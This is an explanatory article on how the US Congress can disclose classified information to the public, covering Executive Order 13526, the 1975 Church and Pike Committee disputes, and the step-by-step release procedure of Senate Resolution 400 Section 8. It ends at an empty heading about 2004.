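# Legislative power to disclose classified information to the public

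## What does it mean for a legislature to disclose a secret?

A legislature discloses classified information when it, or one of its members, publishes facts that the executive branch has marked as secret. In the United States, the executive creates nearly all official secrets and shares many of them with Congress, which needs them to supervise agencies and approve their budgets. Some members come to believe that the public should know a secret the president wants to keep. Both chambers adopted written procedures for settling such disputes in the 1970s, but the Senate has never carried its procedure through to completion. The procedures would also matter if legislators learned in confidence of a dangerous government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

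### Who makes a secret

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) still sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can replace it without Congress's approval. Under this order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with specific authority may make the initial decision to classify information. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

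The damage expected from disclosing information determines its classification level. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Officials can also make a program a special access program, which limits who may know of it more tightly than its classification level alone requires.

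Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. They must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce these limits in court, so the executive mostly enforces them itself.

Anyone who paraphrases, restates or incorporates a secret in a new document must carry its marking forward. This is called derivative classification, and it means that one original decision can produce many classified documents. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the last available government-wide count, from 2017, of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The government then stopped publishing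 the totals because the agencies' data were so poor. A report that congressional staff write from classified files is also classified, although nobody in Congress holds the power to classify.

How far Congress could take over this system by statute is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) notes that the Supreme Court has never directly decided the question. The justices have written that the president's control over national security information comes mainly from the role of commander in chief, but they also suggested in a 1973 case that Congress could impose its own classification procedures.

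Congress created a separate category for nuclear secrets, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. The National Academies describe it as a second classification system beside the president's. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, a section of the US Code, allows the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role the Department of Energy now fills, to release only what can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Obama's order does not change these rules, so rewriting it would not release any weapon designs.

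### Declassification and disclosure

Declassification and disclosure are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Declassification is a change of legal status, in which an authorized official decides that information is no longer classified. President Obama gave that power to the official who classified the information, that person's successor or supervisor, and others with written authority from their agency. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can also declassify intelligence after consulting the agency it came from. All of these officials work in the executive branch. Disclosure means that information reaches people who were not cleared to have it, whatever its legal status.

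Suppose a Senate committee holds a memo, marked Secret, about the failure of a spy satellite. The committee votes to publish it, and newspapers print it that afternoon. Anyone can now read the memo, but until someone in the executive branch changes its status, the agency's copy is still marked Secret and an agency employee who discusses it on an open telephone line is still breaking the rules. The executive order has no provision for publication by Congress, and under the order an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything.

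Even specialists sometimes conflate disclosure with declassification. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the Senate Intelligence Committee as having authority to "declassify" information, which does not fit the order's definition. The difference has practical effects. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department instructs its officials neither to confirm nor to deny the accuracy of classified material that appears in the press. A committee could therefore publish a true finding without the officials best placed to confirm it doing so. Related documents that might put the finding in context would stay classified.

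The reverse can happen as well. An agency may declassify a document and still withhold it on other legal grounds, such as personal privacy.

### Who in Congress learns what

Members of Congress do not need security clearances. Daniel Schuman, a longtime advocate of congressional transparency, explains in the podcast episode *Can Congress Access Classified Information?* that they are constitutional officers and that, at least in theory, the executive orders do not apply to them. In practice, officials can still argue that a member has no "need to know". The House and Senate restrict their members differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Every representative must swear an oath not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow. Senators swear no such oath, but Senate rules still restrict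 what they may reveal.

Aides do need clearances, and few are available. Each member's personal office may generally have two cleared aides, or three for senators on certain committees. Personal aides in the House cannot have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers much of the most sensitive intelligence. A representative who is not on a relevant committee may therefore have nobody in the office to consult about a worrying briefing.

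Most intelligence secrets go to two committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (below, the Senate and House Intelligence Committees). By law the executive must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But each intelligence agency determines for itself which of its activities are significant enough to report, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains. The agency should generally notify the committees in writing within 14 days of deciding that an activity is significant enough.

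The rules are stricter for covert actions, which are operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government means to hide its own role. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and report it to the two intelligence committees. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the president has been able since 1980 to limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the party leaders of each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to the full committees or explain why access has to stay limited.

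The Gang of Four, a still smaller group, includes only the four committee leaders and is based solely on custom. The George W. Bush administration first told Congress about its warrantless surveillance program through this group, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. Critics object that both arrangements leave the leaders unable to consult colleagues or staff. This also limits disclosure, because a committee cannot vote to publish something most of its members have never heard of.

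Congress oversees sensitive Defense Department activities separately, through the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. These committees often learn of an operation only after it has begun, whereas covert action generally requires prior notice. By design, some members sit on both a defense committee and an intelligence committee, which partly closes the gap between the two systems.

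Everyone else in Congress needs permission. A representative who is not on the House Intelligence Committee needs the consent of its chair to see its files, and the chair consults the senior member of the other party. They may grant full access, offer only a briefing, or refuse. Anyone who receives the material must follow the committee's restrictions.

### Five routes to the public

A secret that has reached Congress can go on to the public in five ways.

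| Route | What it needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated declassification | An agency or the president agrees to release the material, usually with redactions (passages blacked out). | The executive can refuse or stall. |
| A statute ordering a review | Both chambers pass a bill, and the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. | Either chamber can block the bill, and executive reviewers can later withhold material. |
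| A committee or chamber vote to disclose | An intelligence committee votes to publish and, if the president objects, the full chamber may have to decide. | A majority of the committee or of the chamber can vote no. |
| One member speaking under immunity | A member who knows the secret reveals it as part of legislative business. | Nobody can reliably stop it in advance, though the chamber can punish the member afterward. |
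| A warning that reveals no content | A member says publicly that something is wrong and keeps the classified facts back. | Officials can dispute the warning but have little means of preventing it. |

Negotiation is the usual route, and it can be very slow. In 2002 the two intelligence committees finished a joint inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 and sent their report to the executive for review. Officials cleared three of its four parts and held back the last, which became known as the "28 pages". Members called for its release and introduced bills and resolutions, but the committees waited for the intelligence agencies to complete their review. The pages came out, with redactions, in 2016.

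A willing president can make disclosure much quicker. In the early 1990s, a Senate committee wanted to release records about Americans missing after the Vietnam War and considered using the Senate's disclosure procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee decided against it because the procedure was untested, the committee would have had to identify and obtain the documents first, and enforcement would have required a vote of the full Senate. Members wrote to President George H. W. Bush instead, the Senate passed a resolution urging him to act, and in July 1992 he ordered the declassification.

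Statutes put more pressure on the executive, but how much depends on the wording. In 1998 Congress had the president set up a group of agencies to find Nazi war crimes records and recommend them for declassification. Two years later it required agencies to make "every effort" to declassify their records on the murders of American churchwomen in El Salvador, for the benefit of the victims' families. A 2002 law made the Defense Department plan the release of information about Project 112, a series of chemical and biological warfare tests, so that veterans who had taken part could get proper health care. In 2014 Congress ordered a review of the documents seized in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden and required a justification for whatever stayed secret. In 2021 it asked only for a study of whether a review of weapons tests in the Marshall Islands would be feasible.

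The law on September 11 records shows how much discretion such an order can leave. In Section 310 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Congress directed the Director of National Intelligence to determine "what, if any" further information about the attacks the government could release. This left the decision to executive officials, who could have complied by finding that nothing more could be released. In September 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise the president, was still pressing for review of two other sets of papers, both compiled by the 9/11 Commission. The Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) identifies them as a summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings and a collection of memoranda concerning senior officials of the Clinton and Bush administrations.

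Of the five routes, only a vote to disclose lets Congress as an institution publish a secret against the president's will and without the executive's editing. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, adopted in 1976, governs these votes in the Senate, and clause 11(g) of House Rule X governs them in the House. Both give the president five days to object before the intelligence committee may publish. The chambers can also debate secrets behind closed doors, as the Senate did in May 1972 when it discussed releasing a classified National Security Council memorandum. Such proceedings remain sealed unless the chamber votes to release them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (2014).

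The last two routes do not require a majority vote. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work. Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971 when he read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. Senator Ron Wyden was more cautious in May 2011, when he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he did not say what the interpretation was.

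A warning of this kind is easiest when the public already knows that the program or law exists. Sometimes a program's existence is itself classified, and Obama's order then allows agencies to refuse to confirm or deny that they have records of it. A legislator who named such a program, even without describing it, would be disclosing a secret.

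## How did Congress publish secrets over a president's objection in 1975?

In November 1975 a Senate committee published a report on plots by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to kill foreign leaders. President Gerald Ford had asked the committee in writing to keep the report secret, and on the day of publication he also appealed to the Senate's leaders. The Senate had no special procedure for such a dispute. Senators disagreed about whether the committee needed the full Senate's permission to publish, and they never voted on the question.

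In December 1974 the newspaper journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. In response, the Senate voted 82 to 4 the next month to create a temporary committee of inquiry, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, with Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, as chairman and John Tower, a Republican from Texas, as vice chairman. The Church Committee took over the investigation of assassination plots from a presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, which had begun to look into reports of them but could not finish. Ford had the commission's papers on the subject sent to the senators.

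### Files in exchange for a review

The committee needed the CIA's own files to investigate the agency. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, published a record of an early meeting at which Ford's officials discussed how far to cooperate. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted to restrict what the committee could see. He feared that the investigations could hurt the intelligence agencies as badly as Senator Joseph McCarthy had hurt the diplomatic service in the 1950s. William Colby, the CIA's director, suggested making Church sign a secrecy agreement. The CIA eventually agreed to open its top secret files, and in return the executive branch would review the committee's draft before publication.

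Accounts differ on how freely the committee then received files. The National Security Archive's *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses* describes a strategy of withholding sensitive intelligence, led by Dick Cheney, then a White House aide. Tower, who was not hostile to the administration, told the Senate that the committee had probably received as much cooperation as it could reasonably expect. He thought the agencies worried mainly about what the public would learn, and much less about what the senators would.

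That worry showed what the agreement had left unsettled. The right to review a draft did not by itself include a right to stop it, and the two sides expected different things to happen if the reviewers objected. Church said that everyone, including the president, had understood from the start that a report would follow. Ford pointed out that he had handed over the material in classified form and had said publicly in June that he trusted the members to handle it with "utmost prudence".

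The committee heard more than 75 witnesses on assassination during 60 days of closed hearings. Church later said that televised hearings would have been a great political attraction and would have done the country grievous damage. By October the committee had a draft report, and it sent copies to the few officials the executive branch had cleared to read it.

### Ford's case against publication

After one of his senior aides read the draft, Colby wrote to Ford that any exposure of these events could only do "grievous damage to our country" and urged him to persuade Church not to publish the report at all. William Hyland, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, objected more narrowly, advising Ford that portions of the report should stay secret on national security grounds.

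Jack Marsh, a senior White House aide, then set out Ford's choices in a memo. Ford could cooperate with publication, try to restrict what the committee published and how widely, or oppose any publication of the report in its present form. Marsh wrote that Kissinger, the CIA and other national security officials believed "official acknowledgement" of the plots would have an "appalling and shattering impact" abroad. Ford ticked the last option, "that no report be published".

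Newspapers had been printing parts of the story for months, so the officials were partly concerned about who would be confirming it. A government can hardly decline to comment, as it can with a press report, when a committee of its own legislature signs a report based on the government's own files.

Ford wrote to all 11 committee members on October 31, and the White House released the text on November 4. In the *Letter to the Chairman and Members of the Senate Select Committee* (1975), he called assassination abhorrent and accepted that Congress should investigate it, but he distinguished between giving secrets to a committee and publishing them. He argued that Congress already had the information it needed to write a law, and that the Justice Department had what it needed to prosecute. He also argued that publication could not be limited to Americans, that hostile governments would exploit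 the report, and that it would endanger people it named or whom foreign agents could identify by studying it closely.

This was a serious argument, and Ford was in a good position to make it. The plots dated from earlier administrations of both parties, so he was not hiding his own conduct, and he had not tried to keep the basic facts from Congress. But in the letter he appealed to the senators' judgment and did not claim that he had legal power to forbid publication.

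Church replied on November 4 that citizens of a democracy must know what their government has done wrong to correct it. The Church Committee answered more fully in its report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). The committee rejected embarrassment as a reason for secrecy and argued that the public needed the facts to judge its recommendations. It added that partial leaks were unfair to the people involved, and that foreigners would in time respect the country more for its candor than condemn it for its misconduct.

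### What the committee took out

The committee did delete references that would have revealed sensitive sources or methods. A longtime CIA employee spent several days going through the text with a member of its staff. Walter Huddleston, a Democratic committee member from Kentucky, described the result of the talks with the agencies as "massive deletions".

Names were harder to settle. The committee considered whether a name added anything to the account and whether printing it might endanger the person's life or livelihood. It used an alias or a job description where it could. Church told the Senate that, of the names the executive wanted removed, the committee had removed 20 and kept about nine. One of the names it kept was that of Henry Dearborn, the ranking American official in the Dominican Republic when dissidents there killed the dictator Rafael Trujillo. Dearborn had been in close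 contact with the assassins, but he had also written to *The Washington Post* about the killing under his own name. The committee kept the names of three CIA officials because the story made no sense without them. It also kept the names of three men who had belonged to the Mafia or linked the agency to it, because the press had already written about them.

One former official went to court to keep his name out. Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that former officials had no right of privacy against Congress when it was reviewing their official conduct, and he called the committee's tests "responsible criteria". Nicholas Horrock of *The New York Times* reported in *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A.* (1975) that Colby was still appealing over 12 names at the last minute.

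### The closed session of November 20

In the summer, the committee had voted to publish the report, and after Ford's letter it voted the same way again. No member dissented in either vote, though one abstained from the second. The committee then asked for a closed session so that other senators could hear the findings before the public did. The session began at 9 a.m. on November 20 and was due to end by 1 p.m. under an agreement. Copies of the report lay on the senators' desks, marked for release to the press at 4 p.m. Senator Milton Young of North Dakota predicted that a closed session would draw more press coverage than an open one.

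The Congressional Record's *Proceedings in Closed Session* (1975) shows that the committee was less united than its votes suggest. Tower said he had first opposed any detailed account because he feared permanent damage to national security. He accepted his colleagues' decision but was still worried. Barry Goldwater, a Republican from Arizona, had signed the report only out of gratitude for the work behind it, and he thought the Senate would come to regret publishing it. He argued that foreign governments give the United States information because it promises them secrecy, and that they would become more reluctant if Congress published reports like this one. Most of the harm so far had come from press leaks, he said, but that was "no reason to throw another log on the bonfire". He did grant that the committee had sincerely tried to keep secrets out of the text.

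The committee's supporters answered the charge of embarrassment better than they answered Goldwater. Huddleston said the members had taken care to separate embarrassment from real harm, and Richard Schweiker, a Republican from Pennsylvania, argued that officials would hesitate to abuse secret powers if they expected exposure. Neither reply shows that allied intelligence services would keep sharing information as before.

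Late in the session Robert Griffin of Michigan, the Republican whip, asked who had the authority to decide whether to publish the report. Rule XXXVI of the Senate required senators to keep the president's confidential communications secret. It also barred disclosure, "without leave of the Senate", of papers on confidential matters that the president or a department head sent at a committee's request. The report drew on such papers, so Griffin concluded that the committee needed a vote in favor of publication, and that the absence of a vote against it was not enough. Otherwise, he argued, any committee or subcommittee could publish whatever classified material the executive gave it, and presidents would stop trusting Congress with secrets. He wanted to wait until after the coming recess because most senators had not read the report.

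Griffin cited a recent case in which the Foreign Relations Committee had voted to release classified documents about an agreement on the Sinai. The documents had already appeared in *The New York Times*. The committee later admitted that it had broken the rules. Carl Curtis of Nebraska warned that the penalty for a senator could be expulsion.

Church and Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat, rejected this reading. They had consulted the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, and reported that he agreed. In their view, Rule XXXVI protected messages to the Senate as a whole, such as those about treaties. As part of their ordinary work, committees often released material that had once been classified. Senate Resolution 21, which set up the inquiry, also authorized the committee to issue reports as it saw fit. Church said the Senate could still stop publication, but only by a vote.

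John Pastore of Rhode Island, who had introduced that resolution in January, was not convinced at first and asked why the Senate was meeting in secret at all if the committee did not want its approval. Mondale replied that senators were there to hear the report, not to adopt it. He said the committee owed its colleagues a briefing on so delicate a subject, and that they might have questions it could answer only in private.

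The argument was about whether Church needed a majority vote to publish the report or Griffin needed one to prevent it. The session ended after about four hours without a vote, and the committee released the report that afternoon.

Legally, the Senate had neither authorized nor forbidden publication. The committee relied on Resolution 21 and on the parliamentarian's advice, which the full Senate never tested. Horrock wrote that the Senate, by refusing to vote, had left the decision to the committee. That describes the practical result well, but on Griffin's reading the committee had broken a standing rule.

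Ford's last appeal rested on the same reading as Griffin's. In the *Letter to Senate Leaders Concerning the Report of the Senate Select Committee* (1975), Ford wrote that he hoped the Senate would "not authorize this publication". On Church's view, the committee needed no authorization, so the Senate could not have stopped the report by withholding it. The following spring, the Senate wrote a procedure for such disputes, in a resolution that the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration dealt with in *Proposed Standing Committee on Intelligence Activities* (1976). Griffin belonged to that committee, as did James Allen of Alabama, who had asked in the closed session whether senators could vote on releasing CIA agents' names.

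### What the public learned

The U.S. Senate's *Alleged assassination plots involving foreign leaders* (1975) has 349 numbered pages in the official catalogue. Some accounts give a lower figure that covers only the main text, which ends on page 285, and not the appendices and separate views of individual senators that follow.

The committee found that American officials had started plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. Neither plot succeeded, and Congolese rivals killed Lumumba in 1961. American officials had also encouraged or known about the plotters who killed three other men: Trujillo, President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam, and General René Schneider, the head of Chile's army. The committee could not establish that any president had ordered an assassination, because the evidence was muddled and officials had spoken in hints so that presidents could later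 deny knowledge.

Two weeks later, on December 4, Church also released a staff study of covert action in Chile (National Security Archive, 2025). Ford's advisers had fought over this subject too. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that several of them warned that an open hearing on Chile would have a "shattering effect" on the willingness of foreign parties and individuals to work with the United States. Ford favored closed sessions, and CIA officials stayed away from the public hearings.

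On February 18, 1976, Ford signed Executive Order 11905, which forbade government employees to "engage in, or conspire to engage in, political assassination". Later presidents issued similar orders. Two CIA directors, Richard Helms in 1972 and Colby in 1973, had already banned assassination inside the agency, and Ford had renounced it before the report came out. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive therefore probably gives the report too much credit when he says Church's insistence on publication ended the official murder of foreign leaders as a policy tool for nearly half a century. Publication did turn internal instructions into a public commitment, which is harder to drop quietly. The committee had also wanted a criminal law, which no president could revoke alone, but Congress did not pass its bill.

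### Did the predicted harm happen?

In December 1975, about a month after publication, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, outside his home. Critics of the congressional inquiries treated his death as proof that disclosing secrets was dangerous. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the killing drew public attention away from the abuses the committee was investigating.

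The evidence does not connect the killing to the report. The committee had examined plots in five countries, not including Greece. The American magazine *CounterSpy* had already identified Welch as a CIA officer, and an English-language newspaper in Athens had printed his name and address in November. The broader argument that the investigations made such exposures more likely concerns the whole year's publicity, much of which came from the press, and would apply even if the committee had kept the report secret.

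What happened to the people the committee named is a better test of Ford's warning. John Rosselli, one of the Mafia figures in the Castro plots, was found murdered in the summer of 1976, and the case remains unsolved. He had also testified in secret, and newspapers had reported his role before the committee did, so we cannot tell from his death how much the committee's report added to the risk.

Ford's diplomatic prediction is even harder to check, because a foreign service that decides to share less has no reason to announce it. Any loss of trust might also have come from the seven months of newspaper stories before the report. Release could be justified even if it did some harm, as long as the harm was smaller than the value of an accurate public record, but nobody in 1975 could measure either.

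### The Pike Committee

The House had a very different experience in the same months. In February 1975 it had created its own select committee on intelligence, by a vote of 286 to 120 according to the House Rules Committee. In July it replaced that committee with a new one, chaired by Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York.

On September 11, Pike's committee published parts of a classified review of what the intelligence agencies had predicted before the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The administration objected to four words about Egypt's forces, "and greater communications security", saying they revealed that the United States could monitor Egyptian communications. The next day Ford cut off the committee's supply of classified material and demanded the return of what it already had.

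The committee needed documents to continue, and by the beginning of October it had accepted a compromise. It would notify the executive before publishing classified material. If the president then certified in writing that release would harm national security, the committee would withhold the material unless a court ruled otherwise. Pike had now given the president something close to a veto, which was more than the chance to comment that Church had promised the executive.

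The compromise worked against the committee in January 1976, when it voted to publish its final report over the administration's objections. Pike argued that the agreement covered individual documents, not the committee's own report. Most of the House either disagreed or did not want to test his argument, and on January 29 it voted 246 to 124 to block publication until the president certified that the report contained nothing that would harm intelligence work.

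The report came out anyway in February, when *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed most of it. Daniel Schorr, a CBS correspondent, had obtained a copy and given it to the paper, and he lost his job at the network over the episode. According to an introduction to a reprint of the Pike Committee report, Schorr said years later that the *Voice* had published virtually all of the report, but he agreed that this had not made it readily available to the public.

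## How does the release procedure work, step by step?

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which the Senate adopted in May 1976 by 72 votes to 22, gave both sides in the dispute over Church's report part of what they wanted. If the president does not object within five days, the Senate Intelligence Committee can publish classified information on its own vote, as Church believed his committee could. If the president objects, the committee needs the approval of the full Senate, as Griffin had argued Church's committee did.

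### From one member's request to the president

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence prints the current text of the resolution with its rules. The committee has at most 15 members, and the majority party has one more seat than the minority. Any member can request a vote on publishing information the committee holds, and the committee must then meet to vote within five days. For other business, five members must request a special meeting, according to the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025).

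Section 8 provides no remedy if the chair ignores a single member's request. Five members together could use the ordinary rule to call a meeting themselves after seven days. Opponents of release could ask for time under another committee rule, which entitles members to a reasonable opportunity to examine all the relevant material before the committee decides what to do with it.

To approve publication, the committee must determine that disclosure would serve the public interest. Section 8 doesn't define the public interest or list harms that members must consider. A majority of those present and voting decides, and five members make a quorum, so three senators could approve publication, though absent members would have at least a day's notice of any special meeting and a strong reason to attend. If the committee votes no, its members may not release the information on their own, and the resolution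 provides penalties for those who do.

After voting to disclose information, the committee must notify the president only if the information is classified, the executive branch submitted it, and the executive branch asks for it to stay secret. If any of these conditions is not met, the committee can publish as soon as it has voted.

The president's chance to object could depend on the word "submitted". If an intelligence officer brings the committee documents that no superior has agreed to share, then on a literal reading the executive branch did not submit them, and the committee could publish them without giving the president that chance. The committee would still have to vote first, because its rules allow public disclosure of classified information only through Section 8. Pike's argument that his committee's own report was exempt would be weaker under Section 8, because the section applies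 to "information", and a report based on agency files is full of information that the agencies submitted.

When all three conditions hold, the committee must notify the Senate's majority and minority leaders of its vote, then consult them, before it notifies the president. The leaders cannot veto the release, but the consultation has no deadline, and the president's five days do not begin until it ends.

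### The president's objection

The five days start on the day after the committee sends its notice. They are calendar days, including weekends and recesses. The drafters wrote "day on which the Senate is in session" elsewhere, when they meant only the Senate's working days. The committee may also meet during a recess, so it could vote to publish a secret during the August recess and release it before the Senate returned, provided that the president did not object.

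An objection stops the release only if the president makes it personally and in writing, gives reasons, and certifies that the threat to the national interest is "of such gravity that it outweighs any public interest in the disclosure". Nobody checks whether the certification is correct before it takes effect.

Senators settled much of this wording on the floor. Raiford (1976) reprinted the exchanges for the Congressional Research Service in *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, added the word "personally" so that an official could not object without the president's knowledge. John Tower asked whether the president would have to appear in person, and Cranston said a signature would be enough. Griffin then proposed adding "in writing".

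Griffin also disliked the draft's standard, which required the president to certify that the threat was "vital". He read out a dictionary definition and asked whether the Senate really meant to limit objections to cases where the life of the nation was at stake. Abraham Ribicoff, the Connecticut Democrat managing the resolution, suggested the present wording. Cranston had also wanted to narrow "national interest" to "national security interest", but he withdrew the idea. Griffin pointed out that economic or diplomatic information might need protection too.

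The changes require the president to sign an objection personally, but they also allow objections on broader grounds, such as protecting a trade negotiation as well as a spy.

### The vote in the Senate

After an objection, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate by majority vote, or the two party leaders can refer it jointly. If the committee refers it, the chair must report the matter to the Senate by the next session day. The Senate must go into closed session and take up the question one hour after convening on the fourth session day after the report, unless the two leaders agree on an earlier time.

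The Senate may debate in secret until the end of the ninth session day after the report. It must then vote immediately, in open session, without further debate and without revealing the information. Anyone can find out how each senator voted, though not necessarily what the vote was about. The Senate can approve publication, forbid it, or return the matter to the committee for a final decision, and it can choose differently for different parts of the material.

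Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican who had served on the Church Committee, objected to the time limit. He thought that publishing secrets against a president's wishes was too serious for a fixed timetable, and he preferred the Senate's normal procedure, under which senators can keep a debate going until three-fifths of the Senate votes to end it. Section 8 prevents opponents of release from doing this, so a simple majority is enough.

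### A worked calendar

Suppose a member of the committee requests a vote on Monday, March 1. In the fast case below, the Senate sits every weekday, everyone in Congress moves promptly, the president uses all five days before objecting, and the two leaders agree to an early closed session. In the slow case, the leaders spend two weeks consulting and the committee takes two weeks to refer the objection. The Senate also sits only from Monday to Thursday and takes a two-week recess in April.

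| Step | Deadline | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member requests a vote | None | Mon., March 1 | Mon., March 1 |
| The committee votes to publish | Five days after the request | Tue., March 2 | Fri., March 5 |
| The committee consults the leaders, then notifies the president | **None** | Tue., March 2 | Fri., March 19 |
| The president objects | Five days after the day of notice | Sun., March 7 | Wed., March 24 |
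| The committee refers the question | **None** | Mon., March 8 | Wed., April 7 |
| The chair reports it to the Senate | Next session day | Mon., March 8 | Thu., April 8 |
| The closed session begins | Fourth session day after the report | Tue., March 9 | Thu., April 29 |
| The Senate votes | Ninth session day after the report | Tue., March 9 | Mon., May 10 |
| The committee publishes | **None** | Tue., March 9 | Thu., May 13 |

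In the fast case, the committee could have published on Monday, March 8, if the president had not objected. An objection can delay release by as little as one day when the leaders of both parties want a quick decision. If the leaders cannot agree on an early date, the closed session begins on Friday, March 12, and the vote comes by March 19.

The slow case takes 73 days. The last few days leave time for a senator to seek a second vote through a motion to reconsider. Senate rules allow this motion on the day of the vote or on either of the next two session days, and Section 8 requires the committee to respect that right when it publishes.

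The process could take even longer than 73 days, because a consultation or a decision on referral could last months. The chair must report by the next session day only when the committee votes to refer the question, so a referral by the two leaders has no such deadline. The committee also has no deadline if the Senate returns the matter to it for a final decision.

### When nobody refers the objection

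The committee or the leaders "may" refer the president's objection to the Senate, but neither is required to. Some summaries obscure this, including the Congressional Research Service's 2025 guide to declassification, which describes the question as going to the full Senate whenever the president objects.

The committee may publish after five days unless the president objects, and a valid objection removes that permission. If neither the committee nor the leaders then act, the information stays secret and no senator outside the committee has to vote on it. If the president objects, a committee that wants to publish must therefore find a second majority, this time to refer the objection to the full Senate. The second meeting may also need higher attendance, because the committee's rules require a majority of its members to be physically present to report a measure or recommendation to the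 Senate, and this probably covers a referral too.

The text that senators debated in 1976 was a little clearer on this point because it included a sentence barring publication after a referral "without leave of the Senate". That sentence does not appear in the version that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2005) printed after the Senate had amended the resolution. The omission would be a weak argument for letting the committee publish on its own after the president objects, since nothing in Section 8 gives it permission to do so. Baker understood in 1976 that the whole Senate would have to vote on such a disagreement.

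Ribicoff pointed to another option if the committee would not refer a disclosure dispute with the president to the full Senate. Under a separate Senate rule, any two senators could bring the Senate into closed session to discuss the dispute. But Section 8's deadlines would not apply, so opponents of release could try to prevent a vote.

### How often did the drafters expect a vote?

Three drafts of the resolution differed widely in how much they required of the full Senate. The draft from the Government Operations Committee, which Ribicoff chaired, would have let the intelligence committee decide whether to disclose information after the president objected. The full Senate would have voted only if some of the intelligence committee's members appealed.

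The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration took the opposite approach. If a report contained executive branch secrets whose publication might harm national security, its draft would have required the intelligence committee to submit the report to the Senate in closed session first. The Senate would then have decided what to publish. This would have moved the decision from the committee to the Senate, so it is less accurate to describe the draft, as Raiford does, as having removed the right to disclose information over the president's objection.

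Section 8 is a compromise between the two. The Senate makes the final decision when the president objects and the committee or the leaders refer the dispute to it, but it does not have to consider every sensitive report.

Senator James Abourezk of South Dakota, who thought this gave the president too much power over Congress, tried to restore the Government Operations version. His amendment would have let the intelligence committee publish over an objection unless five of its members asked for a vote of the full Senate. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican, said it would destroy the cooperation Congress needed from the intelligence agencies. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, and Ribicoff opposed it because it would upset the compromise. The Senate set the amendment aside by 77 votes to 13. Church and Cranston voted with the majority.

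Although Church had published the assassination report without the Senate's permission, by the time of the vote he wanted a settled procedure. He told the Senate that his committee had resolved almost all its disputes with the executive branch by agreement and that the assassination report was one of the few exceptions. He said that those who wanted to keep a secret should bear the burden of proof and that important disagreements should go to the full Senate. He also expected senators to respect secrecy once they had such a procedure.

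The majority did not expect the Senate to vote often. *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, quotes the Government Operations Committee's statement that formal disagreements with the president would occur "only rarely". *The Little-Known Rule that Allowed Congress to Release Devin Nunes's Memo* (Reynolds, 2018) quotes Ribicoff's prediction that a president would seldom certify an objection "so as not to wear out his standing with the Senate". Ribicoff declined to define a grave matter because he did not think senators could tell a president what to consider grave. Cranston similarly said that each senator would have to weigh the competing considerations personally.

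Ribicoff was relying on mutual restraint, but Section 8 does little to enforce it. A president who objects too often risks losing votes in the Senate, but only if someone refers the objections there. Point of Order argues that the drafters intended Section 8 for real deadlocks and did not mean it to be too drastic to use. The post also identifies three points at which the two sides can still settle after the committee votes to publish. The leaders can broker a deal before the president receives notice, the president can drop all or part of the objection, and the committee and the leaders can choose not to refer the objection to the Senate.

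### What changed in 2004

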